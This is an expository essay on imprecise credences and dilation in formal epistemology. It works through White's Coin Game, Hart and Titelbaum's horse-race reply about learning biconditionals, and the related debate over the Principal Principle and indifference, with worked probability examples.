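# "Intuitive Dilation?": Hart and Titelbaum on learning biconditionals with imprecise credences

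## Imprecise credences, dilation and White's Coin Game

Formal epistemology uses probability theory to study belief. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Most work in the field treats every credence as a single number, but some philosophers and statisticians think a rational person's credence can be a range of numbers instead. Strangely, such a person can know in advance that her range for some claim will get wider whatever she learns, which is called dilation. In 2010 the philosopher Roger White used a story about a painted coin to argue that dilation discredits the idea of ranges. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum replied in "Intuitive Dilation?" (2015) that the story was bound to seem strange anyway, because the person in it learns an "if and only if" statement, and learning such statements surprises us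 even when every credence is a single number.

### Credences as numbers and as ranges

On the orthodox view, a single probability function describes a rational person's whole state of belief. The function assigns each claim a number between 0 and 1, and when two claims exclude each other, the number for "one or the other" is the sum of their numbers. Learning follows a rule called conditionalization. If a person learns E and nothing more, her new credence in a claim A is her old credence in A given E:

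new Pr(A) = Pr(A | E) = Pr(A and E) / Pr(E)

Suppose someone rolls a fair die without looking and then hears that the number is even. Her new credence in a six is her old credence in "six, and even" (1/6) divided by her old credence in "even" (1/2), which is 1/3. All the arithmetic of dilation comes from dividing credences in this way.

The usual reason for representing some credences by a range of numbers is that a single number would be 1/2 both for a coin you know to be fair and for a claim on which you have no evidence, although you know a good deal in the first case and nothing in the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), defenders of ranges give the fair coin exactly 0.5 and the unknown claim the whole range from 0 to 1. Even opponents of ranges can see the appeal. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*,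 starts from a biased coin that has come up heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, where the evidence is sharp and the credence should be too. Elga contrasts this with a case, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and no particular number seems right for your credence that the next item will be more toothpaste.

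Philosophers call a credence that spans a range of numbers imprecise, or sometimes "mushy". They model a person who has such credences with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Bas van Fraassen named this set the representor. It is often described as a committee, in which each member is a probability function that assigns an exact number to every claim. If all the members assign a claim the same number, the person has a precise credence in it. Otherwise, her credence is the range that their numbers cover.

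James Joyce, the main philosophical defender of the view in this debate, treats the representor as a formal summary of judgements a person actually makes, such as that one thing is likelier than another, or is evidence for it. No one thinks people have infinitely many probability functions in their heads. The representor contains more information than the ranges of credence it gives to each proposition. Suppose it has just two members, one with credence 0.2 in rain and the other with 0.8. Then "rain" and "no rain" both get the range 0.2 to 0.8, but each member's two credences add up to 1, which the ranges alone don't show.

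When the person learns E, she conditionalizes every function in the set on E, and her new range for A consists of the values the updated functions assign to A. The new range need not be narrower than the old one.

### Dilation

To define dilation we need two terms. The lower probability of A is the bottom of the range that the representor gives A, and the upper probability is the top. (Strictly they are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound, in case the range does not include its own ends.) We also need a partition, meaning a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, such as the possible results of an experiment. Each item on the list is a cell. The partition dilates A when, for every cell B,

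lower Pr(A | B) < lower Pr(A) ≤ upper Pr(A) < upper Pr(A | B)

In words, the old range lies strictly inside the new one for every result the experiment could have. A single surprising result can often make a person less sure of something, but with dilation she can foresee the loss of precision before she runs the experiment, because it happens whatever the result.

Pedersen and Wheeler use this definition in *Demystifying Dilation* (2014). They credit the first systematic study to Seidenfeld and Wasserman's *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993). Seidenfeld and Wasserman called this version "strict" dilation because looser versions allow one end of the range to stay where it was. Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld had already raised the observation in response to a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who discussed it in print in 1974. Seidenfeld and Wasserman treated dilation as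 a counterintuitive effect with consequences for robust Bayesian inference, the branch of statistics that works with a set of starting probabilities instead of a single one. Philosophers took it up widely only after White's paper.

In the standard example, which Pedersen and Wheeler take from Peter Walley, someone tosses a fair coin twice, but in such a way that the outcome of the second toss may depend on the first. You have no idea in which direction the dependence runs or how strong it is. Since the coin is fair, every member of your representor assigns probability 1/2 to heads on each toss. The members differ over the probability, x, of heads on both. Probability theory allows x to be anything from 0 to 1/2, and you know nothing that would narrow it down.

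Now you learn that the second toss landed heads. Each member divides its x by 1/2, so its new credence in heads on the first toss is 2x. A member with x = 0 assigns probability 1 to the tosses differing, so its new credence is 0. A member with x = 1/4, the value for independent tosses, stays at 1/2. A member with x = 1/2 assigns probability 1 to the tosses matching, so its new credence is 1. Your credence in heads on the first toss has therefore gone from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. If the second toss had landed tails, each member's new credence would have been 1 − 2x, which covers the same range. Either way, you end up with no definite opinion about a toss you knew to be fair.

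Most people can accept this once they see that the second toss might be excellent evidence about the first, and that you don't know which way it points. White's example is harder to accept because nobody in it has tampered with the toss.

### The Coin Game

White published the story in "Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence". Hart and Titelbaum call it the Coin Game. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* (2012), retells it with two characters, Jack and Mark, whose names make it easier to keep track of who knows what.

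Jack has a coin that Mark knows is fair. Mark has no idea whether a certain claim, p, is true, but he knows that Jack knows. Jack paints over both faces of the coin so that Mark can't tell heads from tails, then writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other. He tells Mark that the true statement is on the heads side. Then Jack tosses the coin, and Mark sees it land with "p" facing up.

How confident should Mark now be that the coin landed heads?

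When Mark sees "p" come up, he learns that p is true if and only if the coin landed heads, because "p" is on the heads side if p is true and on the tails side if p is false. Hart and Titelbaum's reply focuses on this biconditional, written p ↔ heads. Had "not p" come up, Mark would have learned that p is true if and only if the coin landed tails.

We can follow the standard updating rule with a representor of two members, one that gives p credence 0.2 and another that gives it 0.8. Both give heads 0.5, and both treat p and heads as independent, meaning that to learn either one would leave the credence in the other unchanged. (White's general proof rests on the same assumption, as Topey points out.) The first member then spreads its credence over four cases:

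- p is true and the coin lands heads: 0.1
- p is true and the coin lands tails: 0.1
- p is false and the coin lands heads: 0.4
- p is false and the coin lands tails: 0.4

The "p" side shows in the first and last cases, which have a total credence of 0.5, and heads accounts for 0.1 of that. So if the "p" side shows, this member's credence in heads becomes 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the "not p" side shows, the two middle cases remain, heads accounts for 0.4 of their 0.5, and the credence in heads becomes 0.8. The calculation for the second member is the same with the numbers swapped.

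| Credence in p | Heads, before the toss | Heads, if "p" shows | Heads, if "not p" shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Before the toss, Mark's credence in heads is exactly 0.5. Afterwards it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, whichever side came up. This is dilation as defined above, because the possible results of the toss form a two-cell partition, and in both cells the range extends below and above 0.5.

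A member of the representor that starts with credence x in p ends with credence x in heads if "p" shows, and with 1 − x if "not p" shows. If Mark has no evidence about p, and the representor therefore contains every value of x from 0 to 1, then the credence in heads spreads over the same range.

The arithmetic has a reasonable rationale. Since the true statement is on the heads side, seeing "p" facing up is strong evidence of heads for someone nearly sure that p is true, and strong evidence of tails for someone nearly sure that p is false. Mark's representor has members of both sorts, and Mark has no grounds for siding with either, so Mark's initial spread of credences in p becomes a spread of credences in heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a group of people who hold different precise credences in p. They all start at 1/2 on heads, but after seeing the coin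 land they have different credences in heads. None of them has made a mistake. If one person's state of belief can be divided in the way a group's can, it isn't obvious that Mark has made a mistake either.

### Five claims that cannot all be true

White thinks Mark has made a mistake somewhere, and Topey explains why with five claims that conflict, though each seems plausible on its own.

1. Mark's credence in p starts out imprecise.
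2. Mark's credence in heads starts at 1/2.
3. After the toss, Mark's credence in p equals Mark's credence in heads.
4. The toss does not change Mark's credence in p.
5. The toss does not change Mark's credence in heads.

By claim 2, the initial credence in heads is 1/2, and by claim 5 it is still 1/2 after the toss. By claim 3, the credence in p is then also 1/2, and by claim 4 it must have been 1/2 from the start. But by claim 1, the initial credence in p is a range, so we must reject at least one of the five claims.

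Defenders of imprecise credences accept the first claim for someone with no evidence either way, so it is the one they need to protect. White and Topey use the extreme range, 0 to 1, for simplicity, but any range for p would produce the conflict.

Claim 2 rests on the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that a person who knows the chance of an outcome, and has no more direct evidence about whether it occurred, should set her credence in it equal to that chance. Philosophers dispute the rule's exact statement, but the disputes don't affect this case, because Mark knows the coin is fair and hasn't yet seen anything.

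Claim 3 is also hard to dispute. Once Mark is certain that p and heads are either both true or both false, it would be incoherent for him to have a higher credence in one than in the other.

Claim 4 seems close to common sense. Suppose p is a claim about ancient history. A fair coin lands with a label facing up, and that label would have been on the coin whether p was true or false. It is hard to see how Mark could learn any history from that. Letting Mark's credence in p change also raises a further problem. If it sharpened to 1/2 when "p" came up, it would have to sharpen to 1/2 when "not p" came up too, and then it would be unclear why it wasn't 1/2 from the beginning.

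The remaining claim, claim 5, has a similar appeal. Mark still knows that the coin was fair and the toss was normal, and has since seen only a label, without being able to judge whether it is true.

Under the standard updating rule, claim 5 fails and the other claims hold. In the two-member example, the member that began with credence 0.2 in p still has credence 0.2 in p after the "p" side shows (0.1 out of 0.5), so claim 4 holds. Its credence in heads has moved to 0.2, the same as its credence in p, so claim 3 holds as well. Joyce accepts this result. In a passage that Topey quotes, Joyce describes dilation in this case as "entirely unavoidable on any view that allows imprecise probabilities".

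### What White draws from the clash

White thinks it is absurd to give up claim 5, and that if the standard rule requires it, this is a reason to reject imprecise credences. Part of White's case is a formal argument from van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, the rule that your present credence should match the credence you expect to have later. The rest appeals to intuition. According to Topey, in each of these appeals White describes a situation, states what the dilation account would have you believe in it, and expects you to agree that you don't really believe that.

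The main intuition is that the label is irrelevant. Mark is entirely ignorant about p, so the news that the coin landed "p" side up shouldn't bear on whether it landed heads. Pedersen and Wheeler discuss a version that brings this out, with a second coin in place of the claim p. Someone tosses a fair coin and also a mystery coin, whose bias you know nothing about, and then announces only that the two landed the same way. What could you possibly have learned about the fair coin from the news that it matches a coin you know nothing about? And yet, on the standard rule, your credence that the fair coin landed heads spreads out from 1/2 to nearly the whole scale. (It stops just short of the ends because in this version the mystery coin has at least some chance of landing either way.)

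A second worry is that the paint and labels don't make the coin any less fair. Before Jack painted it, Mark had a perfectly good reason to have credence 1/2 in heads, namely that the coin is fair. Topey finds it wildly implausible that the paint and labels could give Mark a reason to set that knowledge aside. It makes things worse that Mark's range for heads widens whichever side he sees. If only the "p" side widened it, we could at least say that the "p" side was somehow bad news.

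Topey shares these intuitions but reports that Joyce apparently does not, which suggests that they won't settle the matter by themselves. There is also reason to doubt the first. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the label is irrelevant to heads only for someone whose credence in p is exactly 1/2. For anyone with a different precise credence, the label is evidence for or against heads. So a reader who feels that the label can't matter may already be treating Mark's ignorance as a credence of 1/2, and whether ignorance amounts to that is what's in dispute.

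White would be happy with that reading of ignorance. The larger aim of White's paper is to defend the Principle of Indifference, which says that possibilities should get equal credence when the evidence doesn't favour any of them over the others. Mark's evidence favours neither p nor its negation, so under the principle each gets 1/2. If that assignment replaces claim 1, claims 2 to 5 are all true together, because Mark's credences in heads and in p both start at 1/2 and neither credence has to change when the coin lands.

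White's argument matters because imprecise credences had looked like a good way to do without the Principle of Indifference, which has well-known problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one from climate science. Say you know only that ice stays in a certain cloud for between one and two hours. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible times, you get 1/2 for a stay of under an hour and a half. But you could equally well consider how fast the ice falls, which is the inverse of the time and so lies between 0.5 and 1 in suitable units. If you spread your credence evenly over the speeds, a stay of under an hour and a half gets 2/3. The principle gives no reason to prefer one description to the other. A representor that contains every probability function over the possible times avoids the problem, because it is the same under both descriptions. If White is right about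 the Coin Game, we can't use imprecise credences to avoid the problem in this way.

But the clash supports White's argument less than it may seem to. Claims 2 to 5 together require Mark's initial credence in p to be exactly 1/2, so they conflict with every other starting credence, including precise ones. If Mark has decent evidence for p and a precise credence of 0.8 in it, claim 5 fails again, because his credence in heads rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the "p" side comes up. Nobody should object to this, since the true statement is on the heads side and Mark has reason to think that p is the true one. The same goes for an imprecise credence that lies wholly on one side of 1/2. If Mark's range for p is 0.6 to 0.9, his credence in heads moves to 0.6 to 0.9 when "p" comes up and to 0.1 to 0.4 when "not p" does. It becomes less precise both times, but neither range contains the old value of 0.5,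 so this isn't dilation by the strict definition.

White's argument is therefore strongest when the range for p has 1/2 in its interior, as it does when Mark knows nothing about p. Topey mentions a fallback that Scott Sturgeon has suggested in conversation without fully endorsing it. It uses the Principle of Indifference to set a precise credence when the evidence is symmetrical around a single value, as Mark's is, and allows ranges everywhere else. On that view, Mark should start with a precise credence of 1/2 in p, so the Coin Game doesn't count against imprecise credences where they are allowed.

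## Hart and Titelbaum's reply: learning a biconditional is surprising anyway

White blames imprecise credences for the odd result in the Coin Game, but Hart and Titelbaum think it comes from the biconditional that Mark learns when the "p" side comes up. They write in their abstract that the results "were bound to be counterintuitive anyway", because learning a biconditional has surprising effects on precise credences too. If they are right, White's story gives no reason to prefer precise credences to imprecise ones, since the oddity arises with both.

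To support this reply, Hart and Titelbaum need a case with only precise credences in which someone learns a biconditional and the correct answer still seems wrong.

### At the Races

Landes, Wallmann and Williamson (2021) retell Hart and Titelbaum's case, At the Races, in *The Principal Principle, admissibility, and normal informal standards of what is reasonable*. Someone tosses a fair coin, and your credence in heads is 1/2. Speedy is one of six horses in a race. You know nothing about horses or racing, so you follow the Principle of Indifference and set your credence that Speedy won at 1/6. You then learn that Speedy won if and only if the coin landed heads. How confident should you now be that it landed heads?

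It may help to imagine how you could learn such a thing. Say a friend knows both results, and you ask, "Did Speedy win and the coin land heads, or else neither?" The friend says yes. (It's better that you ask. If the friend had volunteered this odd fact, you might wonder why.)

Many people want to answer 1/2. You know that the coin is fair and you know nothing about the horses, so it seems you can't learn anything about the coin from hearing that it matches the race. Landes and colleagues, for example, defend this sort of answer. They describe a farmer who knows that the next goat, Ashley, has a 0.7 chance of being brown. The farmer then learns that Ashley is brown if and only if Francis, another goat, is brown. They think that if the farmer has no other evidence about Francis, the farmer's credence that Ashley is brown should still be 0.7.

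But conditionalization gives 1/6 in the race. There are six possible winners and two ways for the coin to land, which makes twelve equally likely cases. The news leaves six of them:

- Speedy won and the coin landed heads (one case)
- one of the other five horses won and the coin landed tails (five cases)

The coin landed heads in only one of the six, so your credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/6. Your credence in Speedy stays at 1/6.

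On reflection this is sensible. Speedy probably lost, and if Speedy lost, the coin landed tails. The point is easier to see with longer odds. Suppose you hold one ticket in a lottery of a million, and you learn that your ticket won if and only if a fair coin landed heads. You would conclude that your ticket lost and the coin landed tails.

Anyone who keeps heads at 1/2 in the race must also put Speedy at 1/2, because given the news, the two claims are either both true or both false. This triples your credence that Speedy won, though you know nothing about the horse. If the friend had answered no, you would have learned that Speedy won if and only if the coin landed tails. By the same reasoning, tails would stay at 1/2 and Speedy would again go up to 1/2. So your credence in Speedy would triple whatever the friend said, and you could have got the same result for any other horse by asking about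 it.

The Principal Principle ties your credence in heads to the known chance, but it applies only if you have no more direct evidence about how the coin landed. On the conditionalizing view, although the coin is still fair, the friend's answer is such evidence for anyone who thinks Speedy probably lost, just as a glimpse of the coin would be.

### The general rule

We can replace the count with a formula that works for any two independent claims. Let your credence in A be a, and your credence in F be q. The biconditional A ↔ F is true in two cases, with these credences:

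Pr(A and F) = aq

Pr(not A and not F) = (1 − a)(1 − q)

A is true only in the first case, so conditionalization gives

Pr(A | A ↔ F) = aq / (aq + (1 − a)(1 − q))

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are your credence that it is true divided by your credence that it is false, so a credence of 1/6 is odds of 1/5. If we divide the first of the two credences above by the second, we get

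new odds on A = a/(1 − a) × q/(1 − q)

The new odds are the old odds on A multiplied by the old odds on F. In the race, that gives 1 × 1/5 = 1/5, which is again a credence of 1/6.

A fair coin has odds of 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. So when a = 1/2, the credence about the horse stays at q, and the new credence in A is also q.

The formula has only two inputs, a and q, and neither measures how good your evidence is. A credence of 1/2 in one claim, however well founded, doesn't change your credence in the other. This may explain much of the surprise. Your credence in heads rests on solid knowledge of the coin, while your credence in Speedy rests on almost nothing, so you'd expect your credence in Speedy to move to match your credence in heads.

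If neither credence is 1/2, both change. Suppose A and B are independent claims and you have credence 0.7 in each. If you learn that A is true if and only if B is true, your credence in both rises to about 0.84, because two likely claims support each other. If your credence in B was instead 1/6, your credence in A falls to about 0.32.

If your credence in F is a precise value q, learning the biconditional changes your credence in A unless q is 1/2 or you were already certain whether A is true. When q is 1/2, the old odds on A are multiplied by 1, so they stay the same.

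For a fair coin, this doesn't depend on A and F being independent. As Landes and colleagues note, learning A ↔ F leaves A more likely than not-A exactly when "both true" was more likely beforehand than "both false". The difference between those two probabilities is always a + q − 1, however A and F are connected. In the race it is 1/2 + 1/6 − 1, or −1/3, so heads must end up less likely than tails. Suppose, for example, that Speedy could win only if the coin landed heads. Then "both true" starts at 1/6 and "both false" at 1/2, so your credence in heads falls to 1/4, instead of the 1/6 you get when A and F are independent.

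### What this does to White's premise

According to Landes and colleagues, Hart and Titelbaum attack equation (5) in White's paper. This is the premise that Mark's credence in heads should be the same after the toss as before it, and it fails for every precise credence in p except 1/2.

The premise may seem obvious because we treat Mark's ignorance as a credence of 1/2, or because we have a general feeling that you can't learn anything about a coin from hearing that it matches something you know nothing about. The second explanation fits Hart and Titelbaum's thesis. They use the race as evidence that the feeling misleads us, since we also have it about Speedy, where every credence is precise and the correct answer is 1/6.

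White can reply that the Principle of Indifference gives p a credence of 1/2, so heads should stay at 1/2 in the Coin Game. The number of horses matters here. With two horses, the principle would give Speedy 1/2 and the coin would stay at 1/2, but with six it gives Speedy 1/6. Anyone who accepts both the principle and conditionalization, as White does, must then lower their credence in heads to 1/6 after learning the biconditional, even though they know nothing about the race. They have to say that we shouldn't trust our feeling that heads should stay at 1/2 in that case, and defenders of ranges can ask why we should trust it in the Coin Game.

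I think this is the best thing about the example, which would be much weaker if Speedy's 1/6 came from a theory of credence that White rejects.

### From one number to a range

We get from the race back to the Coin Game by applying the formula to each member of Mark's representor. The table gives the results for some precise credences and some ranges.

| Credence in p | Heads, if "p" shows | Heads, if "not p" shows | Does heads dilate? |
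|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | No |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | No |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.9 | No |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Yes |

In the last row, the member with credence 0.1 in p corresponds to someone who hears about one horse in a field of ten. When the "p" side shows, that member comes to assign high credence to tails, while the member with credence 0.9 comes to assign high credence to heads. Each updates as a precise person does in the race, and the wide range is just the set of resulting credences.

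With a range of 0.1 to 0.4, every member's credence in p is below 1/2, so their credences in heads all move in the same direction. Credence in heads dilates when some members have a credence in p below 1/2 and others have one above it, because their credences in heads then move in opposite directions whichever side comes up.

For a fair coin, this holds even if the members don't treat p and heads as independent. The sum a + q − 1 is negative for a member whose credence in p is below 1/2 and positive for one whose credence in p is above it. So when the "p" side shows, the first member's credence in heads must end up below 1/2 and the second's above it. When "not p" shows, the first member's ends up above 1/2 and the second's below it. White's proof assumes independence, which makes the arithmetic easy, but Mark's credence in heads would dilate without that assumption.

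### How far the reply goes

Hart and Titelbaum's argument gives us a reason to distrust one intuition about one story, but it doesn't make dilation intuitive, despite the paper's title. Even if it works completely, it only removes one piece of evidence against imprecise credences. It doesn't affect other reasons to find dilation absurd, such as White's formal argument from the Reflection Principle, which doesn't rest on an intuition about labels.

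Nor does every case of dilation involve a biconditional. In the example with two tosses that may depend on each other, you learn only how the second toss landed, and your credence in the first still dilates. If that bothers you, Hart and Titelbaum's diagnosis won't help. Still, the example is some evidence in their favour. It contains just as much dilation as the Coin Game, yet most people get used to it faster, which is what we'd expect if the biconditional were responsible for part of the strangeness. (It isn't a clean test, because the two stories differ in other ways. In the two-toss example you are told outright that one toss may affect the other.)

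More seriously, the race lacks one of the strangest features of the Coin Game. Your friend is as likely to say yes as no, since each answer fits six of the twelve cases. A yes moves your credence in heads to 1/6, and a no moves it to 5/6. These average to 1/2, your starting credence. This balance holds for anyone with precise credences who conditionalizes. If one possible result would lower her credence in heads, some other result must raise it, so she can't know in advance which way her credence will move.

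Each member of the representor has a similar balance, since its two possible new credences in heads are equally likely and average to 1/2. But Mark's range for heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the same wide range whichever side comes up, so neither result offsets the other.

A defender of ranges can answer that Mark's state of belief is his whole representor, and that the two results leave him with different representors. Suppose Mark later finds out that p is true. If the "p" side came up, he will then be certain of heads, and if the "not p" side came up, he will be certain of tails. So the toss has taught him something that depends on how it came out. That seems right, but it doesn't remove the worry. As long as Mark learns nothing more about p, his range for heads is equally wide after either result, and he could predict this before the toss. No one in the race is ever in that position.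 At the Races therefore helps answer the complaint that the label is irrelevant to the coin, but it helps much less with the complaint that Mark loses his precise credence whatever happens.

The race example doesn't count against a narrower version of White's intuition. Perhaps your credence in heads should stay the same only when your attitude to the other claim is evenly balanced between true and false. Your attitude to the claim that Speedy won isn't balanced, because you think Speedy is five times as likely to have lost as to have won. Mark's range of 0 to 1 for p is balanced. Someone with the narrower intuition can therefore accept a credence of 1/6 in heads in the race and still object to dilation in the Coin Game.

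Anna Mahtani takes roughly this view of the intuition in *The Dispositional Account of Credence*. On Mahtani's reading, our sense that the credence in heads shouldn't change depends on the range for p being symmetrical around 1/2. If the range were 0.6 to 0.8, Mark couldn't rationally keep both that range and a credence of 1/2 in heads after seeing the "p" side.

Mahtani also offers a theory on which Mark can keep both of his original attitudes in White's own version. The theory defines a person's credences by the bets she would make in various situations, where she must name a price for each bet before she knows whether she will be buying or selling it. After the "p" side shows, Mark would always price heads at 0.5. If asked only about p, he might name any number between 0 and 1, for no particular reason. But if he had to price p and heads together, he would name 0.5 for both, since he knows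 that they are either both true or both false. His bets in each situation are coherent, so Mahtani counts him as rational, and his credence in heads never dilates.

Mahtani cannot model Mark with a set of probability functions in the usual way. Any function that obeys the probability rules and assigns probability 1 to "p if and only if heads" must assign p and heads the same probability. Mahtani therefore uses a more complicated model, which includes some functions that break those rules. Hart and Titelbaum can keep the usual model because they accept that Mark's credence in heads changes.

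The race discredits the broad intuition that matching an unknown claim is never informative, but it is irrelevant to the narrow one. Giving people both stories and varying the number of horses might show which intuition they have about the Coin Game. Landes and colleagues suggest using experimental philosophy, which studies such judgements with surveys and experiments, to check what people ordinarily count as reasonable. They think the race is a special case, because knowing that exactly one of six horses wins is already evidence about Speedy. For a simple claim on which you have no evidence, they hold that the known chance should still determine your credence.

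## The dispute over the intuition Hart and Titelbaum reject

Landes and colleagues had their own reason to answer the race example, because they had earlier published an argument with James Hawthorne that relies on much the same intuition as White's. The intuition is that you learn nothing about a chancy event from hearing that it matches something you know nothing about. *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference* (Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues, 2015) uses only single-number credences. It starts from Lewis's rule about chances and concludes that your credence in a simple claim on which you have no evidence must be 1/2.

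Most philosophers who work on rational credence accept some version of the first principle and are suspicious of the second. They think that known chances constrain your credences, but that two reasonable people with no evidence about a claim can start with different credences in it. If the argument works, they can't hold both views.

### Admissible evidence and the two conditions

According to the Principal Principle, you should match your credence in A to its known chance as long as the rest of your evidence is admissible. Suppose the chance of rain this evening is 0.7. Last week's weather is admissible evidence because its bearing on this evening's weather is already reflected in the chance. A reliable report from this evening is inadmissible because it could reveal that it rained. Lewis gave examples of both kinds but no full definition, so philosophers still argue about what else is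 admissible.

Hawthorne and colleagues count evidence as admissible if your credence in A should stay at the known chance once you have it. They then propose two conditions, where F is some other claim:

- **Condition 1:** if nothing in your evidence makes F relevant to A, learning F is no reason to move your credence in A away from its chance.
- **Condition 2:** if you have no evidence about F, learning "A if and only if F" is no reason to move it either.

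In both conditions, F must be contingent, meaning neither necessarily true nor necessarily false. It must also be atomic, meaning it isn't made up of simpler claims the way "it rained and the bus was late" is.

Their example has two medical-style tests, an a-test and an f-test. You know that the a-test has a 0.8 chance of coming out positive, and you know nothing about the f-test. Under Condition 1, your credence in a positive a-test should stay at 0.8 if you learn that the f-test was positive. Under Condition 2, it should also stay at 0.8 if you instead learn that the two tests gave the same result.

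Condition 1 is safe because Hawthorne and colleagues can prove it from their definition of relevance. Condition 2 is essentially White's premise about the coin, extended from fair coins to any known chance and restricted to atomic claims.

### How the conditions lead to 1/2

When you learn A ↔ F, only two cases remain, "both true" and "both false". If x is the chance of A, your new odds on A are

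x/(1 − x) × P(F | A) / P(not F | not A)

Condition 2 requires the odds to stay at x/(1 − x), so the second fraction must be 1:

P(F | A) = P(not F | not A)

By Condition 1, A and F are independent, so the left side is P(F) and the right side is 1 − P(F). The two sides are equal only if P(F) is 1/2.

You don't need Condition 1 if the coin is fair, because learning the biconditional then leaves the probability of heads at 1/2 only if P(F) is 1/2, however heads and F are related.

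The restriction to atomic claims prevents a contradiction. Given two claims B and C, exactly one of "both", "only B", "only C" and "neither" is true, so your credences in the four must add up to 1. If Condition 2 applied to all four, each would get a credence of 1/2 and the total would be 2.

Hawthorne and colleagues anticipate the obvious objection to Condition 2. Learning that A and F match rules out the cases where only A is true and those where only F is true. If you thought one of these likelier than the other, learning this should change your credence in A. They reply that without evidence about F you have no grounds for thinking either case likelier. They also say that your starting credences mustn't determine what is admissible, because then you would have to follow the chance under the Principal Principle only when you already did.

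That worry about triviality is reasonable, but they have to let credences in F matter sometimes. In a footnote they consider someone whose evidence supports a credence of 0.8 in a positive f-test, and they show that a match between the tests is then inadmissible. (If the tests are independent, learning that they match raises the credence in a positive a-test from 0.8 to about 0.94.) So they agree that the intuition that a match is admissible is wrong when there is evidence about F, and trust it only when there is none. Two of them, Wallmann and Hawthorne, later showed in *Admissibility Troubles for Bayesian Direct Inference Principles* (2018) that several kinds of innocent-looking statements are also inadmissible on any Bayesian account, that is, any account that treats credences as probabilities and updates them by conditionalization.

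### Cars, fins and antennas

Titelbaum and Hart objected in 2020 that Condition 2 requires too much of someone who knows nothing about F. In their example, which Landes and colleagues quote, you know what proportion of cars have polished antennas but nothing about the fins. Condition 2 requires you to assume that the share of cars with polished antennas that have polished fins equals the share of the other cars that have unpolished fins. Titelbaum and Hart write that "this strong assumption about the proportions of polished cars hardly seems justified".

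Suppose 80 cars out of 100 have polished antennas, and the owners' decisions about fins are independent of this. Someone picks a car at random and tells you that its antenna is polished if and only if its fins are. How confident should you be that the antenna is polished? It depends on the fins:

| Cars with polished fins | Both polished | Neither polished | Matching cars with polished antennas |
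|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 30 | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 90 | 72 | 2 | 97% |

If 30 cars have polished fins, then 38 cars match, and 24 of those 38 (63%) have polished antennas. The answer is 80% only if exactly half the cars have polished fins.

Landes and colleagues reply that this confuses credences with proportions. You can have a credence of 1/2 that an experiment will succeed without thinking that half of all such experiments do. They are right about this. If you spread your credence evenly over every possible proportion of cars with polished fins, your credence that this car has them is 1/2, and conditionalization leaves your credence about the antenna at 0.8, even though you needn't believe that half the cars have polished fins.

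But we can restate the objection using only credences, by asking why you must be exactly as confident of polished fins given a polished antenna as you are of unpolished fins given an unpolished one. Landes and colleagues answer that this is no more of a commitment than any other precise assignment. That may show that you are allowed to have these credences, but their argument works only if you are required to have them.

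They add that the only way to avoid such commitments is to use another framework, such as imprecise probability, which they think is less clearly connected with decisions. Suppose your representor has a member for each row of the table. Whether you hear that the antenna and fins match or that they don't, your credence in a polished antenna spreads from exactly 0.8 to a range of 0.31 to 0.97. So someone who finds the 0.8 unjustified and wants a range instead has to accept dilation, as in the Coin Game.

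### The goat farmer's questionnaire

The main defence of Condition 2 is that it expresses ordinary standards of what is reasonable. Lewis supported the Principal Principle by asking readers what they would believe in various situations, and Landes and colleagues do the same with their goat farmer, who knows that Ashley has a 0.7 chance of being brown. They ask four questions and supply the answers themselves:

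- With no further evidence, the farmer's credence should be 0.7.
- If the farmer learns that another goat, Finley, escapes, it should still be 0.7.
- If the farmer learns that Ashley and Francis are identical twins, so that one is brown if and only if the other is, it should still be 0.7.
- If the farmer learns that Ashley is brown if and only if Fiona, Felix, Freya and Fernando are all brown, the answer isn't obvious, and a lower credence might be reasonable.

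The third answer is meant to support Condition 2, and it seems right, but the farmer has learned more than a biconditional. If identical twins always have the same colour, and being a twin makes no difference to Ashley's chance of being brown, then conditionalizing on "they are twins" gives a 0.7 chance that both are brown, whatever the farmer thought about Francis before. A test of Condition 2 would require the farmer to learn only that the colours match, perhaps from a neighbour who has seen both goats. If the farmer had treated the colours as independent and had a credence of 0.3 that Francis was brown, conditionalization would then lower the farmer's credence that Ashley is brown to 0.5.

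The fourth answer suggests how unreliable our feelings about biconditionals are. By the authors' own principle, the farmer's credence that each of the four goats is brown should be 1/2. If the farmer treats all the colours as independent, the credence that all four are brown is 1/16, and learning the biconditional lowers the credence that Ashley is brown from 0.7 to about 0.13. The phrase "A degree of belief lower than 0.7 might be reasonable" greatly understates this drop.

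Landes and colleagues warn that anyone who dismisses these ordinary standards will have to give up the Principal Principle too, since it rests on them. But I think we have a reason to follow known chances that doesn't apply to Condition 2. If you bet at 80% on polished antennas among all the cars, you'll break even in the long run whatever the fins are like. If you bet at 80% among only the matching cars, and just 30 of the 100 cars have polished fins, you'll steadily lose.

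### Is Speedy an exception?

At the Races looks like a direct counterexample to Condition 2, because learning that Speedy won if and only if the coin landed heads lowers your credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/6. Landes and colleagues answer that Condition 2 doesn't apply, because Speedy's win is one of six exclusive outcomes. If "Speedy won" means that Speedy won and the other five horses didn't, it isn't atomic. If it means only that Speedy won, your background knowledge that exactly one horse wins is evidence about it.

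This does keep the race from being a counterexample to Condition 2, and the condition needs some such exemption. If it applied to every horse, the credence that each horse wins would be 1/2, and these credences would add up to 3 instead of 1.

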